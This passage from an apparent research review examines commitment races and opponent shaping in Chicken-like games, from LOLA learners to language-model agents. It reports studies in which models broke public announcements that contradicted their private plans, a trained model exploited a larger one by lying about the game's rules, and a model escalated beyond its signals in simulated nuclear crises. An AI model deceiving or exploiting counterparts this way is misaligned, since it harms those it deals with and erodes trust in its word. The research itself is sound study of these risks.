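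This might be why Lu and colleagues found that LOLA went straight whether or not its opponent swerved, though the explanation is an unpublished conjecture from the formulas. If this is right, the pair gets stuck because it overshoots. For two level learners with these settings, the straight-line rule favours going straight only until the probability of going straight reaches about 89 percent. Above that, it pushes them back towards swerving. The first update carries both learners so far past this point that the correction has no effect.

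An experimenter could test the idea by capping the log-odds at 5. By the same formulas, a level pair would then drop back to about an even chance after three updates, jump forwards again on the fourth, and keep repeating this cycle. It would still crash in about 78 percent of rounds. Saturation would therefore explain why the pair stays locked in without the cap, but the update rule would still be what pushes it forwards.

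### Whether capable agents would bind themselves too soon

None of these learners reasons about commitment, whereas Kokotajlo's agents deliberately commit early because they expect others to yield. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had invented a decision theory meant to let rational agents cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, replied that such races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments.

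In Yudkowsky's example, two sides divide $10 and both get nothing if they don't agree. He considers $5 fair. If the other side commits to demanding $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other side gets slightly less than $5 on average. For a demand of $9, the probability would be slightly below 5/9. The other side therefore gains nothing by demanding more than $5, however early it commits.

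In Chicken, the same policy requires very few refusals. If the fair outcome is for both to swerve, a player who always goes straight should expect no more than 0. When its opponent refuses to swerve with probability *r*, that player averages 1 − 101*r*, so refusing one time in a hundred removes the gain from leading. The refuser loses about 1 point per round compared with always swerving. Against a frozen policy, it loses those points without any benefit, because the policy can't respond. The two sides also need similar ideas of fairness. If one of them sincerely thinks it deserves $6, about a sixth of deals fail, which is still far milder than the all-out war in Kokotajlo's example.

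Kokotajlo agreed with this reasoning but didn't think it removed the problem. The argument in *The Commitment Races problem* covers only agents that ignore how their options came about, which excludes an agent that turns down $4 because the demand was unfair. He expected agents that deserve to be called rational to cope. He was less sure that the first powerful AI systems would be rational in this sense, since developers might build in a standard decision theory, or a system might adopt one early because it works well when no other agents are around. By the time the system could improve its own reasoning, it might already be in a race. In later comments Kokotajlo was more hopeful, arguing that most agents will have learned or evolved some defences against exploitation, and that bullies gain much less when many of their victims fight back.

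A naive learner has no such defence. It follows the slope of its payoff against its opponent's current behaviour. If the opponent always goes straight, doing so steadily removes any tendency to refuse. For the learner to keep refusing, its training would have to include opponents that back down when refused, and its learning method would have to credit refusal for making them back down.

Some people expect advanced AI to avoid the problem by being updateless. An updateless agent picks the policy that was best before it learned the facts and sticks to it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, having promised to give the agent $1,000 on tails if it would have paid $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and they ask for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $450 on average, so the agent pays even though it can no longer gain. For the same reason, it doesn't swerve just because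 the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that an opponent can influence any agent whose actions depend on what it learns about that opponent. An agent that declines to learn avoids this but has to rely on its initial beliefs. If two updateless agents each start out expecting the other to back down, both will commit to aggression and end up in conflict. An agent can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on the facts.

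Soto also doubts that superintelligence would be enough. A more intelligent agent understands more game theory, but the opponents it has to predict are more complex too. Soto considers it less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligences will settle on the same well-defined degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily. A naive learner is at one end of the scale of updatelessness because it responds to everything its opponent does, and a frozen policy is at the other because it has stopped learning.

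In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) look for something in between, for agents that committed before they had thought of every relevant possibility. In their version of Chicken, Alice faces an opponent that predicts her policy and plays a best reply. She loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves, and nothing if she goes straight and the opponent swerves. She commits to always going straight, expecting the opponent to foresee this and give way. When the opponent goes straight anyway, she considers for the first time that some opponents might be "crazy" and never swerve. A closed-minded Alice keeps her commitment, while an open-minded Alice works out what probability she should have given to crazy opponents at the start and swerves if it is above one in ten.

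But a sane opponent that predicts Alice is open-minded can exploit this by going straight, which makes her think of crazy opponents and swerve. She then loses 1 to an opponent she could have beaten. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both optimal by the agent's revised beliefs and safe from this trick, and they prefer the optimal rule. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that any revocable commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that Alice loses nothing in expectation, judged by the probabilities she should have started with. For example, if half of all opponents are crazy, she loses 5 on average by always going straight and 1 by swerving.

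A shaper that trained only against naive learners is in Alice's original position, because it has only met opponents that yield. If it kept learning after deployment, it could discover that some opponents don't yield, but an opponent could then teach it to give way by crashing into it a few times.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, argues that an agent can take as long as it likes to commit, provided that it doesn't look at the other side's commitment first. Both sides should then claim close to half of whatever they are dividing, and attach moderate penalties to their claims. If the claims overlap, each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own claim leaves over. It also destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which it falls short of its own claim.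 A small overlap then does little damage, but a large one can still destroy most of what is being divided. Two claims of 51 percent leave each side with 47 percent, two claims of 55 percent leave each with 35, and two claims of 60 percent leave each with 20.

The author once gave this solution a 75 percent chance of working, then reported a "potentially fatal flaw" three days later. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had bound itself before that opponent could have known about the exception. This wouldn't encourage more opponents to bind themselves, because the exception couldn't have influenced them. But if agents add such exceptions, an opponent can benefit from binding itself rashly and in ignorance after all. Learners would also find it hard to follow the advice not to look, because they learn by responding to their opponents' behaviour.

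### Delays, conditions and joint plans

If agents can't be relied on to commit wisely, designers could change how commitments work. The proposed boomerang protocol would require a delay before any commitment becomes binding. Agents register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and have a fixed period in which to withdraw them. Before the period ends, each agent files a final decision, scrambled so that nobody else can read it yet. Only the agent that registered later may make its decision depend on the other's.

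Suppose Alice registers a commitment to go straight, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen hers. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can file a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers, so she goes straight and he swerves. They can also use the delay to agree on a better outcome. In the proposal's example, Bob would swerve into a shrubbery and lose 20. He offers instead to declare Alice the winner and pay her 1 if they both stop. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose only 1.

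The delay deals with the damage from a double commitment, but agents will still rush to register because the first to do so has the advantage. The protocol is meant to confine this race to the beginning and leave time for thought afterwards. It depends on everyone using the same system, because an agent that could bind itself credibly elsewhere would avoid the delay. An agent might also refuse to withdraw even when it came second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

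The simplest equivalent for learners is to update in turn, but this wouldn't stop two LOLA learners from crashing. Suppose both start with a 0.5 probability of going straight, and both have a learning rate and a look-ahead rate of 0.01. After its first update, player 1 always goes straight. Player 2 can see this but still expects player 1 to retreat, so its own slope is 1 − 100 + 100, or +1, which pushes it toward going straight too. Player 2 would need a rule like Bob's, which gives way to an earlier commitment.

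Agents could also make their commitments conditional from the start. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that no one-sided promise leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but that Kalai and colleagues (2010) showed commitments can do so if each depends on the other. Each player commits to cooperating if the other has made the same commitment, and neither then gains by backing out. In Chicken, an agent could commit to swerving if its opponent has made the same commitment, and otherwise to going straight. Two such agents would both swerve, and an opponent that knew of the commitment would gain nothing by going straight.

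This requires agents to see each other's commitments in detail. In the version by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), the agents read each other's source code, which Zhu and colleagues consider impractical in many settings. The agents' conditions also have to match. If two agents each promise to swerve only for opponents with the right commitment, but disagree about which commitment is right, they will crash. The two systems in Kokotajlo's example had a similar problem because they defined bullying differently. Agents might then race to establish their own conditions as the standard.

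Zhu and colleagues offer a simpler arrangement, in which learners don't have to reveal their full strategies. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the combined plan, and decides whether to commit to it. If everyone commits, the environment enforces the plan for that step. Otherwise, each agent chooses its own action. Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and the best one for both players.

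The agents' learning method is itself a form of shaping, because each agent adjusts its proposals partly to influence whether the others commit. To do this, it uses either the others' actual policies or estimates of them. In several kinds of social dilemma, agents using this method earned more than agents that learned independently, paid each other through contracts or relied on a mediator.

In Chicken, the result would depend on what the agents do when they fail to agree on a plan. If both would play the mixed equilibrium, each expects −0.01 without a plan, so both accept a plan to swerve, which is worth 0. But if one agent would always go straight without a plan, its opponent can do no better than swerve, and the agent going straight expects +1. It then has no reason to accept a plan worth 0. The agents would no longer compete over their promises, but they could still compete to seem more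 likely to go straight if they fail to agree.

### A safety net for failed bargains

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, assumes that some negotiations will fail and looks for ways to make failure less harmful. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes the situation it has in mind, in which two AI systems first have a period when each can think, develop new abilities and make commitments that limit how it will later bargain. They then bargain, each knowing exactly which procedure the other has committed to.

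In this model, an agent can make a partial commitment early, such as a published rule to treat both sides symmetrically, and put off the rest until it has learned more. It can also close the channels through which it would hear of the other side's commitments. Suppose Alice is working on a sophisticated bargaining procedure that she can't yet commit to. If Bob knows that she won't hear of any commitment he makes in the meantime, he has less reason to make an aggressive one. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because Bob might close his channels as well. Schelling's negotiator who can't receive messages has the same advantage and causes the same problem.

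DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, or even hold accurate beliefs about each other. This suits learners, which are often wrong about their opponents. But DiGiovanni's model has only two agents, and it leaves out private information and the unreliable commitments that learners mostly make.

The centre's main proposal is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). They consider people who send representatives to play a game for them, and ask whether the people can agree on new instructions guaranteed to leave nobody worse off.

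In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni gives two examples. Agents might bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but agree that if talks fail, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Or an agent might give its successor a surrogate goal, a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. Opponents would then threaten the surrogate goal, and carrying out the threat wouldn't harm what the first agent cared about. Neither approach requires the agents to agree on what is fair.

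*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that do this automatically. Each program has a default strategy and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. The programs compute the outcome of their defaults. If both rules give the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they play their defaults. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of this work, agents that are transparent enough to each other plausibly have selfish reasons to use such programs. If all of them do, each gets at least as much as it would from the deal it likes least.

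A safety net of this kind can make agents more aggressive. Suppose the two players in Chicken agree to replace the crash with an outcome worth −1 to each, the same as swerving while the other goes straight. Going straight is then never worse than swerving, and it is better when the other player swerves. The 2 percent limit calculated earlier for binding blindly therefore rises to 100 percent. If both players go straight as a result, each gets −1, whereas two cautious players might have averaged −0.01.

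DiGiovanni therefore suggests that an agent should join only if the other side's demands don't depend on whether it joins. Some researchers want a stricter condition, that an agent demands no more than it would have if it had known the other side would refuse to join. An agent that always demands 60 percent meets the first condition but fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent without the prospect of a safety net.

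The 2024 result also relies on the strong assumptions that agents commit at the same time, can each check how the other would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect anyone who opts out to bargain harder against them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists later work on three remaining obstacles: the temptation to demand more, the risk of signalling aggressiveness, and disagreement over which improvement to use. That disagreement could recreate the original bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* assumes less transparency, because it studies promises that others can check only after the event.

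Early commitments could also rule out these arrangements. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment, which would put a new kind of time pressure on developers. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default but thinks hasty commitments could prevent this.

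The most practical version for learners may be to keep an agent's basic commitments separate from the software that handles renegotiation, an option DiGiovanni mentions in passing. Developers could add such a layer to a frozen or saturated policy without retraining it. The policy would still go straight, but the layer could replace the crash with another outcome if the other agent had a matching layer.

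### Welfare functions instead of greed

Levi and colleagues propose a remedy for shapers themselves. Their leader still predicts the follower's best reply to each of its strategies, but it maximises a "welfare function", which need not be its own payoff. A greedy function is the leader's own payoff, as before. An egalitarian function is the payoff of whichever player does worse, and a fairness function is highest when the two payoffs are equal. They call the resulting strategies welfare equilibria, although two of them played together may not be an equilibrium in the usual sense.

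In Chicken, two egalitarian leaders both choose the mixed equilibrium and get −0.01 each, while two greedy leaders crash. But the best function depends on the game. In Bach or Stravinsky, the worse-off player gets 1 at either concert, so an egalitarian leader cannot choose between them. Two fairness leaders mix their choices and get 0.67 each. In a game Levi and colleagues designed for this comparison, fairness gives both players 0, while the egalitarian function gives them 2 and 3.

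They also ask whether a selfish agent would ever want to give up greed. In the tandem game, they let each player choose a welfare function and then play the strategy it recommends. Efforts can range from −2 to 3, and the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 greedy | Player 2 egalitarian | Player 2 fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 greedy** | −30, −30 | −6.24, −11.24 | −6.24, −11.24 |
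| **Player 1 egalitarian** | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 fair** | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Greed is strictly dominated here, so each player does better with another function whatever the other player chooses. Against a greedy opponent, a player loses 30 by being greedy and 11.24 by being egalitarian. Against an egalitarian opponent, a player loses 6.24 by being greedy and nothing by being egalitarian.

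The ceiling of 3 on effort affects the size of these losses but not the conclusion. If the ceiling is *b*, a greedy player pedals at *b* and an egalitarian one at ½. By the game's formula, greed then lowers the player's score by (*b* − ½)² against an egalitarian opponent and by 3(*b* − ½)² against a greedy one, so greed is worse at any ceiling above ½. This result holds only when the opponent is also a leader. A true follower would cut its effort to −2 in response to an effort of 3, and the greedy player would gain 5.

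The same comparison in Chicken gives a weaker result. A greedy player that always goes straight gets −0.01 against an egalitarian opponent, because that opponent goes straight one time in a hundred. An egalitarian player would get the same. Against a greedy opponent, a greedy player gets −100 and an egalitarian one gets −1.99. So greed never helps against these opponents and is sometimes disastrous. The egalitarian player in effect follows Yudkowsky's policy of refusing just often enough that its opponent gains nothing by leading.

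In practice an agent may not know which welfare function suits its opponent. Levi and colleagues address this with Welfare Function Search, which runs many copies of the contest in parallel. In each copy, the agent starts with a randomly chosen welfare function and uses exact LOLA to pursue it. At the end of an episode, all the agents' strategies are reset. For each copy, the search then draws one past result at random for each function and adopts the function whose result gave the agent the highest payoff. The agent therefore chooses its function selfishly, even if the function itself is not selfish.

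The search ran in Chicken for three episodes of 1,000 learning steps, with 100 copies. Against naive learners, a searching agent quickly dropped the egalitarian and fairness functions and earned as much as exact LOLA does. When two searching agents played each other, both dropped the greedy function and avoided the crash. The same method could therefore exploit a follower and avoid conflict with another leader.

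The search can do this only because it gets to start again. In the first episode, about one pair in nine consists of two greedy agents, and these pairs have to crash for the search to learn that greed is a mistake. The search also counts only the reward at the end of each episode, so crashes before then don't count against it. This works in a simulation if the simulated opponent resembles the real one, but it doesn't help two agents that meet only once or whose first crash is irreversible.

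The welfare functions also compare the two agents' payoffs directly, so the result can change if one developer measures payoffs on a different scale. Levi and colleagues give a corrected version, but an agent has to work out both sides' leader strategies before using it.

They tested the search against naive learners and against itself, but not against an agent whose developer had permanently set it to use the greedy function. A searching agent would probably learn to give way to such an opponent, since its greedy copies would keep crashing while its other copies lost only a point or two. That developer would then win every time, and so would have a reason to lock in the greedy function before the other side did.

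## Shaping between language-model agents

Most agents that companies now deploy are large language models, which act by writing text. They can adapt through training, which changes their weights, and between training runs they can respond to their context, the instructions and messages they have received so far. Even if a developer fixes the weights, the agent can still react to its opponent. Researchers have tested shaping and commitment in language-model agents only since 2025, and mostly in separate experiments.

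### One model shapes another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reports the main shaping experiment. LOLA's derivatives require too much computation for large networks, and SHAPER stores what it learns about its opponent in a kind of memory that language models lack. The paper's method, ShapeLLM, puts this information in the prompt instead.

Training is divided into trials of five episodes, each with 20 rounds. The naive learner is given the rules and the previous round's moves, and updates its weights after every episode to increase its payoff. The shaper is also given a running count of each outcome since the trial began. It updates its weights only after the whole trial, to increase its total payoff over all five episodes, so it can learn to choose moves that raise its later payoffs by changing what its opponent learns. Both agents are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model with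 about two billion parameters. Each picks its move by producing a single token (a word or part of one), without writing out any reasoning first.

In the paper's version of Chicken, both players get 2 if both swerve and −5 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
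|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In each of ten runs of Chicken between naive learners, one learner ended up going straight and the other swerving, so their average of 2.00 doesn't mean that both swerved. Which learner won varied between runs. When one of the two was a shaper, the shaper always won. Early in training, it sharply cut its chance of swerving, and the opponent gave way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper got almost the maximum of 4, while its opponent got far less than the 1 it would have got from mutual defection.

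In these results, language models gained by leading in Chicken, which is the first mark of a race. But every run paired a naive learner with either a shaper or another naive learner. No published experiment seems to have put two language-model shapers against each other in Chicken.

### Shaping or just slowness

The shaper's slow learning rate is another possible explanation for the Chicken result. In the main experiment, it was a tenth of the opponent's. The researchers lowered it to make training more stable, but a slow learner can win at Chicken without any shaping.

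The mixed equilibrium in this version of Chicken is to go straight one time in seven. If two naive learners start with the same probability of going straight, and it is higher than that, the speed rule worked out earlier favours the slower learner. The researchers tested opponents that initially went straight in roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters of rounds, all well above one in seven. The shaper won each time, averaging 3.00, 2.99 and 2.95. Against the most aggressive of the three, the researchers gave the shaper an even lower learning rate, less than a twentieth of the opponent's.

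One control experiment gave a naive learner extra information about past rounds but kept its normal learning rate. The learner averaged 2.60 against one opponent and 1.00 against another. The two opponents differed only in the letters that stood for their moves, which changed how often the model went straight at the start. A shaper facing the second opponent averaged 2.99. Extra information therefore isn't enough to win, and the starting policy matters a great deal. Slower learning could still explain the shaper's success, because no run slowed a naive learner to the shaper's rate.

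Speed is a less plausible explanation in the prisoner's dilemma. A slow learner that always defects gives its opponent no reason to cooperate, yet the shaper kept its opponent cooperating even as the shaper defected more and more. So the paper gives good evidence that language models can shape each other, but its result in Chicken may be due more to speed than to shaping.

### The same shaping rule on both sides

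Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) come closer to having two shapers interact. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, they used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment to train models against current and earlier copies of themselves.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it led to a higher payoff than expected. Let A₁(*t*) and A₂(*t*) be the advantages of the moves in round *t* for agents 1 and 2. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(*t*) in agent 1's update with

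A₁(*t*) + βγ A₂(*t*) Σ γ^(*t*−*k*) A₁(*k*)

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ gives less weight to distant rounds. If agent 1 has been doing better than expected, the extra term favours moves that help agent 2. If it has been doing worse, the term favours moves that hurt agent 2. This teaches something like tit-for-tat without calculating the opponent's next update.

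In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 1, models trained this way averaged 2.96 against themselves, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. Ordinary reinforcement learning also made models from several families greedy, including some that had started out fairly cooperative.

The researchers' new game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Two agents divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one as to the other. Each agent has only half of the information needed to work out who values the coins more. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If their requests add up to more coins than there are, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. Two agents trained to maximise their joint payoff averaged 49.9 each, and two greedy agents averaged 27.5. When a greedy agent played one trained to maximise joint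 payoff, the greedy agent got 50.6 and the other got 17.5. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6 against each other and 26.2 against greedy agents, so they mostly avoided exploitation.

The method isn't fully reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to use the same settings on another model family failed. The games also lack the fourth mark of a race. In Trust-and-Split, giving way to a greedy agent earns 17.5, while being greedy too earns 27.5, so the game has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

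The extra term might make things worse in Chicken. After an unexpected crash, both agents have done worse than they expected, so the term discourages each from helping the other, including by swerving. The ordinary term still favours swerving if another crash is likely, so the result would depend on β. This is an inference from the formula, which nobody seems to have tested in Chicken.

### Messages and promises in Chicken

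Other researchers have tested commitments in Chicken using models that don't learn during the game. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,535 scenarios, including 379 Chicken scenarios based on real AI risks. Each of 15 models played both sides. On average, they reached the best joint outcome in 77 percent of the Chicken scenarios, with rates from 36 percent for Qwen3 8B to 92 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

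The researchers then retested six of the models with prompts that also described ways to make agreements. A trusted mediator who privately recommended actions helped most across all the games. In Chicken, however, binding contracts raised the share of crashes from 6 to 38 percent, and non-binding messages raised it to 26 percent. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve, which is much the same reason that LOLA pairs crash.

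This is the clearest measurement so far of language-model agents colliding because of what they believe about each other's commitments. It isn't a commitment race, though, because the supposed commitments were to swerve, the researchers wrote them into the prompts, and nothing made either side keep them. A contract that enforced swerving would have prevented the crashes.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that messages had the opposite effect. It tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters in Snowdrift, a game whose payoffs have the same order as Chicken's. Each player gets 3 if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. Each pair played ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message from each agent before every move.

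Without messages, both agents changed their move every round in 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen agents and 526 of 599 pairs of Granite agents. Most of these pairs moved in step, giving way together in one round and colliding in the next. Across the four models, messages reduced the rate of switching in Snowdrift by 51.6 percentage points, and average payoffs rose.

The results probably differ partly because Lorè and colleagues' agents wrote their own messages and could respond to broken promises in later rounds. They also had more room to improve, because many pairs had been colliding every second round.

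Announcements can't reliably bind language-model agents. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90 percent of the announcements that models broke had contradicted their private plans. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, which created payoff gaps from the first round.

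The simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) suggest that a record of honesty may not help much either. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 percent of its games, Gemini in 71 percent and GPT-5.2 in 62 percent. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled 70 percent of the time, so an opponent that learned to trust its early signals would have misjudged the later ones.

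### What can bind a language-model agent

A language-model agent can be bound by more than its own words, but the other side often can't see what binds it.

| What binds the agent | How long it lasts | What the other side can see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Usually only the agent's behaviour |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Until the deployer edits it | Usually only the agent's behaviour |
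| Limits set by the principal (the person or firm it acts for) | Until the principal relaxes them | Whatever the principal discloses |
| Published program | Until its author replaces it | The code, if the other side can analyse it |
| Enforced contract | For the term of the contract | The agreed terms |

Commitment can backfire when opponents can't see it. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten models play each other in single rounds of Chicken without knowing which opponent they faced. The 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 went straight in 96 percent of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 8-billion version scored 69.6 and the other two scored over 87. Its opponents couldn't tell that they were facing a committed player, so they couldn't respond by swerving.

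A system prompt can bind an agent by changing what it considers. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) reports that assigned roles can lead agents to act in character and ignore the payoffs. A deployer could use such a role to make an agent stubborn. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) treats the choice of prompt as a game in which the models are fixed and each player's strategy is its prompt. But a prompt, like a model's name, influences an opponent's choice only if the opponent learns about it.

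A principal can also limit what its agent can accept. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) suggests that a cap on the number of bargaining rounds, or an automatic check that blocks unprofitable deals, could act as a commitment. Both resemble Schelling's bet with a third party. The paper bases this suggestion on its findings but doesn't test either measure as a commitment.

Published code is much easier to inspect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies language models that write programs to play for them, where each program can read the other's code before it moves. The paper first tests whether models can tell from a program's code if it would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, even without informative class names or comments. Programs that make random choices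 were harder to judge, which matters for commitments to refuse an unfair demand with some probability.

The researchers then had agents based on the Kimi K2 model write programs for the prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game. Each program played ten rounds, and then the agent that wrote it could replace it. Agents instructed to use deception did not substantially outperform their opponents. The experiment didn't include Chicken, so it doesn't show whether an agent would publish a program that always goes straight before its opponent could do the same.

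Reading code is a limited way to verify commitments. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which program analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work showing that letting agents simulate each other can enable new threats and leave the agents worse off.

Contracts avoid some of these problems because someone else enforces them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents write contracts in code or ordinary language. The terms take effect automatically, and another language model judges the ordinary-language contracts. *CoopEval* (2026) compares contracts, mediators, reputation and repeated play in four social dilemmas, which again do not include Chicken. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested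 Agent Societies* (2026), all the models in that comparison defected without these mechanisms, and contracts and mediators worked best.

### Whether the weights lead

An agent's weights change much more slowly than its context. But as with simpler learners, changing slowly isn't enough for an agent to lead, because its fixed behaviour also has to reward the response the agent wants.

Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI. In this game, the player with the winning hand values the coins more, and the small model learned to exploit the large one partly by telling it that scissors beat rock. The large model, running with little reasoning, often accepted this. When the researchers instead trained a new learner against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the learner found that cooperating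 earned the highest reward. Both opponents were frozen, but only the Advantage Alignment agent had learned to punish greed and forgive it afterwards.

A leader also needs an opponent that responds to it. The small sequence models of Weis and colleagues adapted enough within a game that others could extort them. But Lorè and colleagues' Qwen and Granite agents often switched moves regardless of the payoffs, so an opponent could not reliably have made them swerve by going straight. More capable models may respond more sensibly, but someone would have to measure this before treating their learning in context as the follower and their learning in weights as the leader.

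### Early and double commitments

No published experiment seems to let a language-model agent choose when to bind itself, so evidence for the third mark is indirect. In the ShapeLLM control, changing the letters for one player's moves was enough to change who won. A developer whose model will keep learning in a Chicken-like game could therefore gain by making it aggressive before it meets its opponent.

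But developers also have a reason to wait. Once a model is released, others can train against it, as happened to GPT-OSS-120B. This training teaches opponents to swerve if the model always goes straight in Chicken, but it also teaches them to exploit any weakness the model has. Freezing a model early therefore helps its developer only if the developer has found a policy that works against opponents trained to beat it.

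For the fourth mark, the work on small learners is still the best guide to what two language-model shapers would do. ShapeLLM adapts ideas from M-FOS and SHAPER, which crashed almost constantly in the 2026 tournament after training only against naive learners. ShapeLLM agents have also trained only against naive learners, so they would plausibly crash too. Lu and colleagues largely avoided crashes by gradually training M-FOS agents against each other, but nobody has reported trying this with language models in Chicken.

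Large models may behave more cautiously, since most of those in GT-HarmBench usually swerved without special training. It is unclear how long that caution would last if they were trained further for their own payoffs. Piche and colleagues saw cooperative habits disappear under such training, but they used games where defecting was the best reply. In the ShapeLLM version of Chicken, the same kind of training left one naive learner swerving and the other going straight.

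## Experiments and theorems that could settle the question

Whether learners that shape each other race to commit depends on when they choose to commit, and no published experiment lets them choose the timing. An experiment that did could be quite small, because most of its parts already exist. Theorems about learning rules would help show how far its results generalise.

### Three hypotheses that can fail

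One hypothesis is that shapers race. As their opponents become more aware, they commit earlier and with less knowledge, and earn less as a result. A second hypothesis is that shapers de-escalate as their opponents become more aware. A third is that the effect depends on the game, with awareness speeding up commitment in Chicken but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

The racing hypothesis fails if shapers commit no earlier against other shapers than against naive learners, or if committing early doesn't lower their payoffs. The de-escalation hypothesis fails if more aware opponents lead to earlier commitments and lower payoffs in any of the games. The third hypothesis fails if awareness has the same effect in every game.

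### The freezing experiment

Two agents play a repeated game and update their policies after every round. Before each round, either agent can freeze its policy for the rest of the run. Each agent uses a separate rule to decide when to freeze, and learns this rule by trial and error over many runs, much as M-FOS learns to pick its next policy. Naive learners get a freezing rule too, so any difference between opponents comes from their awareness, not their ability to freeze.

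The experiment would vary five things:

- the game: the prisoner's dilemma, mild Chicken (with the 2026 tournament's payoffs), harsh Chicken (with a crash payoff of −100) or Battle of the Sexes
- freezing: impossible, visible to the opponent or hidden from it
- the opponent's awareness: order 0, 1 or 2, or a consistent learner like those COLA aims for
- the opponent's learning rate: a quarter of the agent's own, equal to it or four times as high
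- the first policy: random or chosen by the agent

That makes 288 combinations, but the games are small enough that running them all takes little compute. The learners should adjust their probabilities directly, because policies stored as log-odds can get stuck even when no one has frozen them.

Visibility should matter a great deal to a shaper but make no difference to a naive opponent, which reacts only to behaviour. Suppose a LOLA learner in harsh Chicken goes straight half the time, has a look-ahead rate of 0.01, and faces an opponent frozen at going straight. Without information about the freeze, it predicts that the opponent will retreat, and its slope is +1. With that information, it can set the predicted retreat to zero, and its slope becomes −99.

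An agent may be better off not knowing what another agent will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies players who can give up some payoff to find out what another player will do. If players are instead rewarded for finding out, the observed player becomes the leader. In one of the paper's games, this cuts the observer's payoff from 2 to 1. A later version of the freezing experiment could therefore let agents choose whether to observe each other.

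Agents also need something to learn, so that those that freeze early miss knowledge they could have gained. The experimenter can hide which of the two moves is the firm one, so that agents have to find out by playing. When an agent freezes, an observer with the same history would guess which move is firm and what kind of learner the opponent is. The observer's accuracy measures what the agent could have known at that point.

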